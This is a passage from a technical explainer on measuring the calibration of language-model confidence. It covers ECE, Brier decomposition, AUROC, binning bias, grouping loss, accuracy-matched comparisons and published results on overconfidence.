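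The better method also changed in eight settings under AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The averages over all 20 settings were:

| Score | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

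The two token scores have almost the same average ECE, but they erred in opposite directions. After the bare question, token confidence averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. After the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Which version was better calibrated therefore depended largely on how often the model was right. The AUROC figures differ because the original prompt also improved how token confidence ranked the answers in every setting.

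Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short answer. Adding it to the plain question raised token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while asking for a probability made little difference to the ranking. This is probably because a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, which makes "Canberra" an improbable first word even if the model is fully confident that it is the capital.

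The 0.287 figure is therefore partly due to a poor baseline. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that already asked for a short answer, the shift in ECE fell to 0.113, and no change in which method did better was clear enough to count. With lettered options, the shift in ECE was also small for four of the five models. Testers can avoid much of the problem by computing token confidence under the prompt they will use in practice. They also need to set any cut-off under that prompt, since a cut-off of 0.5 would reject most answers after the bare question and accept most of the same answers after the original prompt.

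### Contradiction probes for confidence

Testers can also probe the confidence scores themselves for contradictions. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three measures that need no correctness labels:

- Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores that one answer gets under differently worded prompts, averaged over questions.
- Stability is the same calculation for differently worded answers with the same meaning.
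- Sensitivity compares answers with different meanings. It takes the average difference in confidence between two groups of answers, subtracts the average difference within one group, and ignores the sign of the result.

One of their examples is a biology question whose right answer is "ovary". GPT-4o's scores were:

| Score | Three ways of writing "ovary" | "Fallopian tubes" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
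| Token confidence | 0.80, 0.44, 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.95 |
| P(True) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence is perfectly stable here, but the wrong answer gets the highest score. The scores are also incoherent, since 0.90 and 0.95 add up to 1.85, which is more than 1. Token confidence varies with the wording because it measures how predictable a string is, and "ovary" and "the ovary" are different strings. That variation is a fault only when a tester treats the score as the probability that the answer is right.

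The example also shows a weakness in the sensitivity measure, which ignores the sign of a change. Stated confidence has a sensitivity of 0.05 even though it moved in the wrong direction. Confidence doesn't always need to change when the meaning does, either. A model evenly split between two answers should give each 0.5. When only one answer can be right, a stricter test is to check that the probabilities add up to no more than 1.

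Xia and colleagues tested nine models on four sets of factual questions. Of the confidence measures they compared, stated confidence was the least robust to changes in the prompt. For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because those prompts changed the scale from numbers to phrases and swapped "probability" for "certainty", while the other methods were tested only with milder rewordings of the instruction to answer.

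P(True) had the best AUROC but was fairly fragile: its scores for the same television answer ranged from 0.38 to 1.00. Only P(True) and token confidence had higher sensitivity than random numbers. Two methods that learn from labelled answers gave stable scores under rewording, but they also gave similar scores to answers with different meanings.

A confidence score can be well calibrated overall yet fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and a scorer that based its confidence only on the question's difficulty. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, because easy questions have more right answers. But it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence, so it could not help a user choose among them.

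Kim and Kang found related faults by giving models answers to rate. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a right answer with the standard form raised stated confidence by 0.114. Across all four question sets, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the right answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it was lower. When a model had answered wrongly, its stated confidence was about the same for its own answer as for the right one.

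### Confidence and willingness to commit

This bias towards a model's own answers would make sense if stated confidence reflected the model's tendency to give an answer more than evidence that the answer was right. Kumaran tested that idea with a two-stage design borrowed from experiments on rodents. In those experiments, an animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right to show which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial, and its willingness to wait indicates its confidence.

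In Kumaran's version, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in a separate request. Neither request mentions abstention. In a later request, the model sees the question and its answer, and chooses between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The standard wording warns that some questions have no right option and recommends caution.

The main experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B, without extra reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83% across the eight combinations of model and question set. Every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

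Kumaran then compared how well each score predicted the two outcomes:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the probability that an answer the model later gave had higher confidence than one it withheld. If it exceeds the AUROC for correctness, the confidence score predicts whether the model gives an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

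| Score | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten phrases | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out one combination in which Gemma 4 answered 100 almost every time.

The pattern held when Kumaran removed the warning from the prompt, although GPT-4o's abstention rate on trivia questions fell from 72% to 35%. It also held in four models that reason before answering, tested on four question sets. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16.

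### Could a threshold explain the gap?

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. A model might estimate its chance of being right and abstain whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate would then predict abstention better than it predicted correctness.

Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.6 and the other half 0.9, is right 60% and 90% of the time respectively, and abstains when its confidence is below 0.75. Its confidence perfectly predicts whether it abstains, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because many of the answers at 0.6 are right and a few at 0.9 are wrong. The two AUROCs differ by 0.30 even though the confidence is a calibrated estimate of correctness only.

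There is good evidence that models use something like confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its scaled token confidence was about 77%, and that it abstained less as confidence rose. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or any other factor tested. The researchers also altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed its activations towards the pattern for low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they pushed them towards the pattern for high confidence.

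To test the threshold explanation, Kumaran used token confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. For each combination, Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from token confidence, then kept the remainder that the line did not explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were the same evidence plus random noise, this remainder should predict neither correctness nor abstention.

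The remainder of the ten-phrase scores predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77. It hardly predicted correctness (median 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). In several combinations, answers with a lower remainder were more likely to be right, which we would not expect if the remainder held extra evidence of correctness. In the reverse calculation, token confidence with the stated part removed still predicted both correctness (median 0.69) and abstention (0.63).

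These results count against the idea that stated confidence is the token evidence plus reporting noise. They don't rule out a threshold for abstaining, because an error in the model's estimate of correctness could affect both its stated confidence and its decision. Suppose the evidence supports every answer at 0.7, but the model estimates half at 0.8 and half at 0.6, and abstains below 0.7. The remainder, stated confidence minus token evidence, is then +0.1 or −0.1. It predicts every decision but carries no information about correctness, even though the model decides solely by its faulty estimate of correctness. This test therefore can't distinguish Kumaran's separate "commitment" component from an error that affects both the report and the decision.

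The test is even weaker for models that reason before answering. Their stated confidence predicted correctness better than their token confidence did in four of the seven combinations where both scores were available, so token confidence is a poor measure of their evidence.

#### Evidence from activations

Kumaran also trained classifiers, called internal readouts, on Gemma 4 31B's activations to look for its decision to commit or abstain. Just after the answer, before any request to commit or abstain, one readout predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the model answered.

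The two readouts relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation. Along the pattern for the decision, the answers fell into two separate clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the model's 15.3% abstention rate. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results.

Some of this contrast is expected under either explanation. A model's decision follows from its own computation, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. Gemma 4's decisions also had little to do with correctness on these questions. It abstained on 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, so it is unsurprising that the two patterns are nearly unrelated.

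Finally, Kumaran changed Gemma 4's activations while it was deciding whether to abstain, using the pattern that separated high from low stated confidence, minus anything shared with token confidence. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The experiment shows that something specific to stated confidence can influence the decision, but not whether it is a willingness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. Either way, high stated confidence is better evidence that a model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

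### Internal readouts

Internal readouts can also detect errors that stated confidence misses. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and trained readouts to recognise them in small Qwen and Llama models. The readouts separated corrupted chains from clean ones with AUROCs above 0.98. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two extreme values, and answers at both were wrong about equally often. But the same readouts did no better than about chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found little evidence that gaps between readouts and outputs arise because a model knows the truth and conceals it, at least in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Their readouts judged answers more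 accurately than the models' output probabilities did, by 20.6 percentage points for GPT-J on one set of factual claims but by less than one point on a set of yes-or-no questions. Much of the advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. Cases where the readout was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common on only one of the three question sets.

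## How calibration is defined and scored

Stated, token and agreement confidence can all give a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, so the same formulas can score any of them. For each answer, the tester needs the confidence p and a correctness label z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(z = 1 | p = c) = c

for every confidence c that it gives. In words, the share of right answers among those with confidence c is exactly c.

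*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) calls this condition confidence calibration, because it covers only the answer the model chose. A stricter condition requires the probabilities of the other options to be calibrated too. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. Confidence calibration tests only the 50%, but the patient may care more about whether the 10% is right. Most studies still test only the chosen answer, as do the formulas below.

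### One example and four scores

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 14 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 100 | 74 | 26 | 0.74 | +0.04 |

A reliability diagram plots such results with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. This model is overconfident at (0.9, 0.80), which is below the diagonal, and underconfident at (0.6, 0.65), which is above it. The diagram shows the size and direction of each calibration error, but a point based on five answers looks the same as one based on 500 unless the tester labels each point with its number of answers.

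Overconfidence, the average confidence minus the accuracy, is 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04. This figure understates the problem, because the errors at the two levels have opposite signs and partly cancel. Expected calibration error avoids the cancellation by ignoring the signs. If group k contains nₖ of the N answers, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

where accₖ is the group's accuracy and confₖ its average confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers. It doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, which is why Michael and colleagues reported overconfidence separately.

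The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the 100 answers is 19.4, which gives a Brier score of 0.194 (lower is better).

Squaring the difference is what makes honest confidence pay. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model gives it a confidence p, the expected score is

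q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. With a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 and a confidence of 1 has 0.30. Without the squaring, the confidence of 1 would do better, at 0.30 against 0.42, and a model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate. Statisticians call a score that rewards honest probabilities a proper scoring rule.

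AUROC measures discrimination. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(the two are equal)

The example has 74 × 26 = 1,924 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 of them, the two are equal in 940, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 312. Ties get half-credit, so AUROC is (672 + 470)/1,924 = 0.594, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random confidence scores. The half-credit matters because language models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which produces many ties. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the formula without it. Applied literally here, that formula gives 0.349, which would wrongly suggest that the model was more confident when it was wrong.

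AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the model's scores from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.99 and 0.98 would leave its AUROC at 0.594 but raise its ECE from 0.08 to 0.246. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and found that good calibration did not always come with good ranking.

### Splitting the Brier score

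The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score combines three quantities. When every answer in a group has the same confidence, and a is the overall accuracy,

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(accₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum measures miscalibration, and in the example it is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007. The second sum, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. It is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. The last term, the variance of the outcomes, is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. Together they give 0.007 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.194.

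Resolution is subtracted because it is useful. If the model gave every right answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer a confidence of 0, resolution would equal the whole outcome variance and the Brier score would be 0. In the example, the model's resolution is less than 3% of the outcome variance.

The outcome variance depends only on accuracy, so a Brier score means little without the model's accuracy. A score of 0.10 would be good for a model that is right 74% of the time but poor for one that is right 95% of the time, which could score 0.0475 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.95. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore compares models with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options with a confidence of 0.25 in each guess.

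The miscalibration term squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it also highlights severe overconfidence that ECE can miss. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that an ECE of 0.05 could come from mild errors throughout or from a small cluster of very confident wrong answers. If every answer is five points too confident, the miscalibration term is 0.05² = 0.0025. If 95 answers in 100 are perfectly calibrated and the other five, grouped separately, are wrong at a confidence of 1, the term is 0.05 × 1² = 0.05, which is 20 times as large.

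### A model that always says 74%

Another model that gives the same 100 answers but attaches a confidence of 0.74 to each is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate, like the uniform model described earlier. The last row of the table shows the original model after a tester recalibrates it by replacing 0.9 with 0.80 and 0.6 with 0.65, the shares of answers that were right at each confidence level.

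| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.1940 | 0.594 |
| Always 0.74 | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 or 0.65, after recalibration | 0 | 0.1870 | 0.594 |

The constant model has a lower ECE than the original, as expected, and also a slightly better Brier score. The original model gains 0.0054 from resolution but loses 0.007 to miscalibration. Recalibration removes the loss and keeps the gain, which gives the original model the better Brier score. The recalibrated values were set and tested on the same answers, which makes the result look better than it should; a real test would set them on separate answers. The original model is therefore more useful to anyone who can correct its confidence values. No correction could give the constant model any resolution, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

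Chidambaram and Ge tried the constant trick on a widely used image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that figure as its confidence for 40,000 others. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 with temperature scaling, though the classifier's answers did not change. The Brier score, summed over all categories, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. They found that several influential papers reported only accuracy and ECE, or mainly discussed those two, and neither measure can detect the trick. They recommend always reporting a proper scoring rule as well.

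Language models can produce a milder version of this without any trick. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared kinds of confidence on 842 questions, using small Qwen models that were right 28% of the time. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement confidence (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement confidence had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence did well on ECE mainly by staying close to the average accuracy. Its resolution may come partly from differences in difficulty between the question sets, since the researchers recalibrated it separately for each combination of model and question set.

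Two models can also have nearly the same ECE for different reasons. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.234 for GPT-4o and 0.235 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.812. GPT-4o's Brier score was also 0.234. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate, so GPT-4o was probably close to certain almost every time.

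### How grouping and sample size change the result

The example has only two confidence levels, so the groups are obvious. But token confidence can take almost any value, and two answers rarely share the same one, so the tester has to sort answers into bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice.

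Wide bins can hide calibration errors. If the tester put all 100 answers from the example into a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.78, the accuracy 0.74 and the ECE 0.04, half the earlier figure. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning never makes the calibration error look larger than it is, though it can make the error look far smaller. They constructed cases in which every bin appears perfectly calibrated although the true error is at least 0.49, because confidence is too high for half the answers in each bin and too low for the other half. In a test on an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

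Small bins have the opposite fault, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gave 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 40 a confidence of 0.6. It would rarely get exactly 54 and 24 right, and its ECE would average about 0.04. Some of the 0.08 in the example may therefore come from chance. The overconfidence at 0.9 is probably real, since a calibrated model would get 48 or fewer right only about 1.5% of the time. The underconfidence at 0.6 could easily be luck, since a calibrated model would get 26 or more right about 30% of the time.

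ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance deviations in either direction add to the error instead of cancelling out. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins, and consistently measured a substantial ECE. They found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers, and that bins holding equal numbers of answers are less biased than bins of equal width. They proposed using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. When they used ECE to choose a recalibration method for ten image classifiers, it agreed with a more careful estimate in only three cases, while their proposed version agreed in seven.

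Another remedy, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts the expected noise from each squared gap:

(confₖ − accₖ)² − accₖ(1 − accₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

In the example, this reduces the miscalibration term from 0.007 to about 0.003. Some methods don't use fixed bins. Kernel smoothing, one of the alternatives listed in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), estimates accuracy at each confidence level by giving more weight to answers with similar confidence. The tester still has to decide how similar the confidence must be.

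Stated confidence also complicates binning because it clusters on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up at least 78% of the confidence scores from each of six models. Most equal-width bins are then nearly empty, and a small change in the boundaries can move a large share of the answers into a different bin. For the same GPT-5.2 answers and confidence scores on one set of multiple-choice questions, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. The simplest solution is to give each common value its own bin. Michael and colleagues did this for certainty, adding an eleventh bin for a confidence of exactly 1 so that answers given as certain were not mixed with those at 0.95.

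ECE is unreliable when it is computed from too few answers, however the bins are chosen. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured ECE on random subsets of a 771-question dataset about gender bias. ECE averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.038 on subsets of 50 questions, and 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.008 on subsets of 500. The 0.008 understates how much ECE would vary across fresh sets of 500 questions, because each subset contained about two-thirds of the dataset and so overlapped heavily with the others.

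### Opposite errors in different subjects

Even with unlimited answers and perfect bins, calibration on average can hide opposite errors, as in the earlier example of medicine and geography. Correcting such errors improves the Brier score. Suppose the 60 answers to which the recalibrated model gives a confidence of 0.80 include 30 about medicine, with 18 right, and 30 about geography, all of them right. The ECE is still 0, but the Brier score would fall from 0.187 to 0.163 if the model gave the medicine answers a confidence of 0.60 and the geography answers 1.00. That improvement is more than four times the model's resolution.

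Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration: estimating the grouping loss of modern neural networks*, study this missing improvement, which they call grouping loss. It arises when answers with the same confidence have different chances of being right. A classifier with grouping loss can be perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet give individual cases a confidence far from their true probability. They found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, especially when the test data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss in language models, both in groups defined by the researchers and in groups that a decision tree found by searching for answers with similar errors.

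Adjusting the scores by confidence level cannot fix this, because such methods treat all answers with the same score alike (*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, 2026). They would change the medical and geographical 0.80s by the same amount. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement. As defined in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), it requires a model's scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. If medicine is on the list, a user with a medical question gets a guarantee that holds on average across medical questions.

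The guarantee covers only the listed groups, and a longer list needs more labelled answers. A tester who searches hundreds of small groups will also find some that look miscalibrated by chance. The list can't include every possible group, because some groups contain a single answer, which is either right or wrong. To be calibrated on those, the model would have to assign 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one.

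### Comparing models with different accuracy

Suppose two models attach a confidence of 0.9 to everything they say. One is right 60% of the time and has an ECE of 0.3, while the other is right 80% of the time and has an ECE of 0.1. Their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use this kind of case to argue that raw scores are a poor basis for comparing models. For a model that always gives the confidence q and has accuracy a,

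ECE = |a − q| and Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

When q is above 0.5, the Brier score improves as accuracy rises, and so does ECE until accuracy reaches q. The second model looks better calibrated although it is no better at judging its own answers.

Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open-model configurations on five datasets. Each pair was either a small and a large model from the same family or one model with less and more reasoning. Across the 40 combinations, differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so the more accurate configuration usually had the lower ECE, as the formulas predict for overconfident models. The reported 95% interval, −0.81 to −0.45, may be too narrow because the 40 points come from the same few models and datasets.

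They then controlled for accuracy in three ways:

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring 80% down to 60%, each right answer counts as 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as 0.4/0.2 = 2.
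- Candidate-aligned comparison puts both models' answers into a shared pool and has each model rate all of them.

With the two models that always say 0.9, any of these comparisons would produce a tie. Real models give less tidy results. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 71.7%. The ECE of their stated confidence was:

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
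|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model scores much better than the smaller one on raw ECE, clearly worse after reweighting, and about the same on shared outcomes. It again scores better when both models rate the same answers.

Yang and colleagues call it a ranking reversal when the model with the better raw score loses under a matched comparison. They found 265 reversals in 720 comparisons, which covered three kinds of confidence, both scores and all three forms of matching. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than ten points. For ECE, at least one form of matching reversed the ranking in 86 of 120 combinations of models, dataset and kind of confidence. Many reversals were too small to be certain of, and only 31 of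 the 86 combinations passed a strict test, which required that chance be an unlikely explanation for both the raw and the reversed result. For the Brier score, 84 combinations had a reversal and 45 of them passed. Clear reversals therefore occurred in roughly a quarter to three-eighths of the combinations, often enough to make a raw ranking unsafe to rely on.

#### What matching leaves out

Instance-aligned comparison discards the questions that only one model got right. Yang and colleagues kept a median of 78% of questions and a minimum of 55%. The discarded questions are those on which the models differ most, and a good confidence score should have been low for the wrong answers among them. Reweighting keeps every question but can depend heavily on a few wrong answers when a model makes very few mistakes. In the worst case, the weighted sample was only as informative as a sample 14% of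 its size, though in 115 of 120 cases it was as informative as one at least half its size.

Matching can also penalise a model for justified confidence. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always says 0.8, while another is right 60% of the time and always says 0.6. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the first model's answers to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.2, against 0 for the second, so the weaker model scores better. Now suppose the stronger model is right on every question the weaker one gets right, and matching keeps only the questions that both get right or both get wrong. That leaves 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones from every 100 questions, so both models are 75% accurate. The stronger model's ECE is then 0.05 and the weaker model's is 0.15. The two methods rank the models in opposite orders, although both were perfectly calibrated before matching.

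Reweighting assumes, as Yang and colleagues state, that a model's confidence in its right answers and its confidence in its wrong ones would each stay the same at a lower accuracy. This assumption fails for a well-calibrated model, which would become less confident if the questions got harder. Reweighting raises the share of errors but leaves the model's confidence in each answer unchanged.

Raw and matched scores therefore suit different purposes. Someone deciding how far to trust a model's 90% confidence on their own kind of question should use the raw gap, because being wrong 40% of the time at that confidence is worse than being wrong 20% of the time. A researcher who wants to know whether a larger model is better at judging its own answers, and not just more often right, needs to control for accuracy. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution-aligned result and using the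 instance-aligned one to corroborate it. AUROC is also useful because it compares the confidence given to right and wrong answers and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The two models whose confidence is always 0.9 both get an AUROC of 0.5.

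## How well calibrated current models are

Language models are still overconfident in most published tests. The degree of overconfidence varies widely, mainly with the difficulty of the questions, so a single calibration figure means little without a description of the test that produced it.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They tested five models marketed as reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o3, and six chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier. The models answered true-or-false trivia, school science questions, logic problems from a law school admission test, and reading comprehension questions. They also judged ready-made answers and took a new test called LifeEval.

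Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, but this gap combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. They were overconfident on the logic problems, where they got 58.6% right, and on the ready-made answers. All but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on the science and reading questions. The models would have looked better calibrated on a test with more science questions and fewer logic problems.

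These figures also depend on how the researchers processed the answers. They kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic problems from 230 to 86. They also rescaled a model's probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question when those probabilities did not add up to 1. A model that gave four options 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would count as 54% confident in its answer. Rescaling makes the scores comparable, but it hides incoherence that a contradiction probe would detect.

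### LifeEval

In LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so the model's probability can be checked without waiting for the outcome. The probability of dying at age i is the chance of surviving every year up to i, multiplied by the chance of dying at i. Adding these probabilities over the range around the guess gives the true probability that the guess is close enough.

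Suppose an 80-year-old has a 6% chance of dying at 80, a 6.5% chance of dying at 81 if still alive, and a 7% chance at 82. A guess of 81, give or take a year, is then right with probability

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.065 + 0.94 × 0.935 × 0.07 = 0.18

A well-calibrated model would report 18%. The tester can compare the two probabilities directly, without the noise of marking single answers right or wrong. The tester can also make the question harder by narrowing only the range.

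On the hardest questions, with a range of one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average and the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a range of 20 years, they reported 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Reasoning models did much better than chat models:

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
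| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Confidence given as a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed well. Differences in accuracy therefore cannot explain the gap in ECE, though they can in many other comparisons.

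The slope shows how little a model's confidence drops as questions get harder. A model with the same confidence for every question would have a slope of about 1, because each point of lost accuracy would add a point of overconfidence. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with the width of the range, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

The chat group includes some older and smaller models, which could explain part of the difference between the group averages. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as its chat model V3, so comparing those two is more informative. R1's ECE was 0.031 and V3's was 0.124. The researchers told every model to reason step by step, so R1's advantage probably comes from its training or its longer reasoning. LifeEval is an unusual task, since a model that remembers the life tables can calculate the answer.

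### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Part of the effect is regression to the mean rather than bias, and that part would appear even in a perfectly calibrated model.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. It correctly identifies 75% of each kind. Of the questions it classifies as easy, it gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% right, and of those it classifies as hard, it gets 60% right. If it reports 80% and 60% confidence accordingly, it is perfectly calibrated. But a tester who sorts the questions by actual difficulty will find that its average confidence is 75% on the easy ones, 15 points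 too low, and 65% on the hard ones, 15 points too high. Both gaps arise only because the model misclassifies some questions.

This explanation fits LifeEval only in part. The model is given the width of the range, so the difficulty isn't hidden, and any noise must arise when the model converts that width into a probability. Regression to the mean also doesn't explain the chat models' average confidence of 66.5%, unless their confidence is suited to an easier mix of questions than the test contained. Michael and colleagues accept that difficult questions account for some of the overconfidence they measured. They add that a model may also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

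For anyone reading a benchmark, the practical consequence is that a collection of very hard questions will make almost any model look overconfident.

### Results for models from 2026

Tests of newer models use several measures, and a ranking on one says little about a ranking on another.

#### Brier scores on ConfidenceBench

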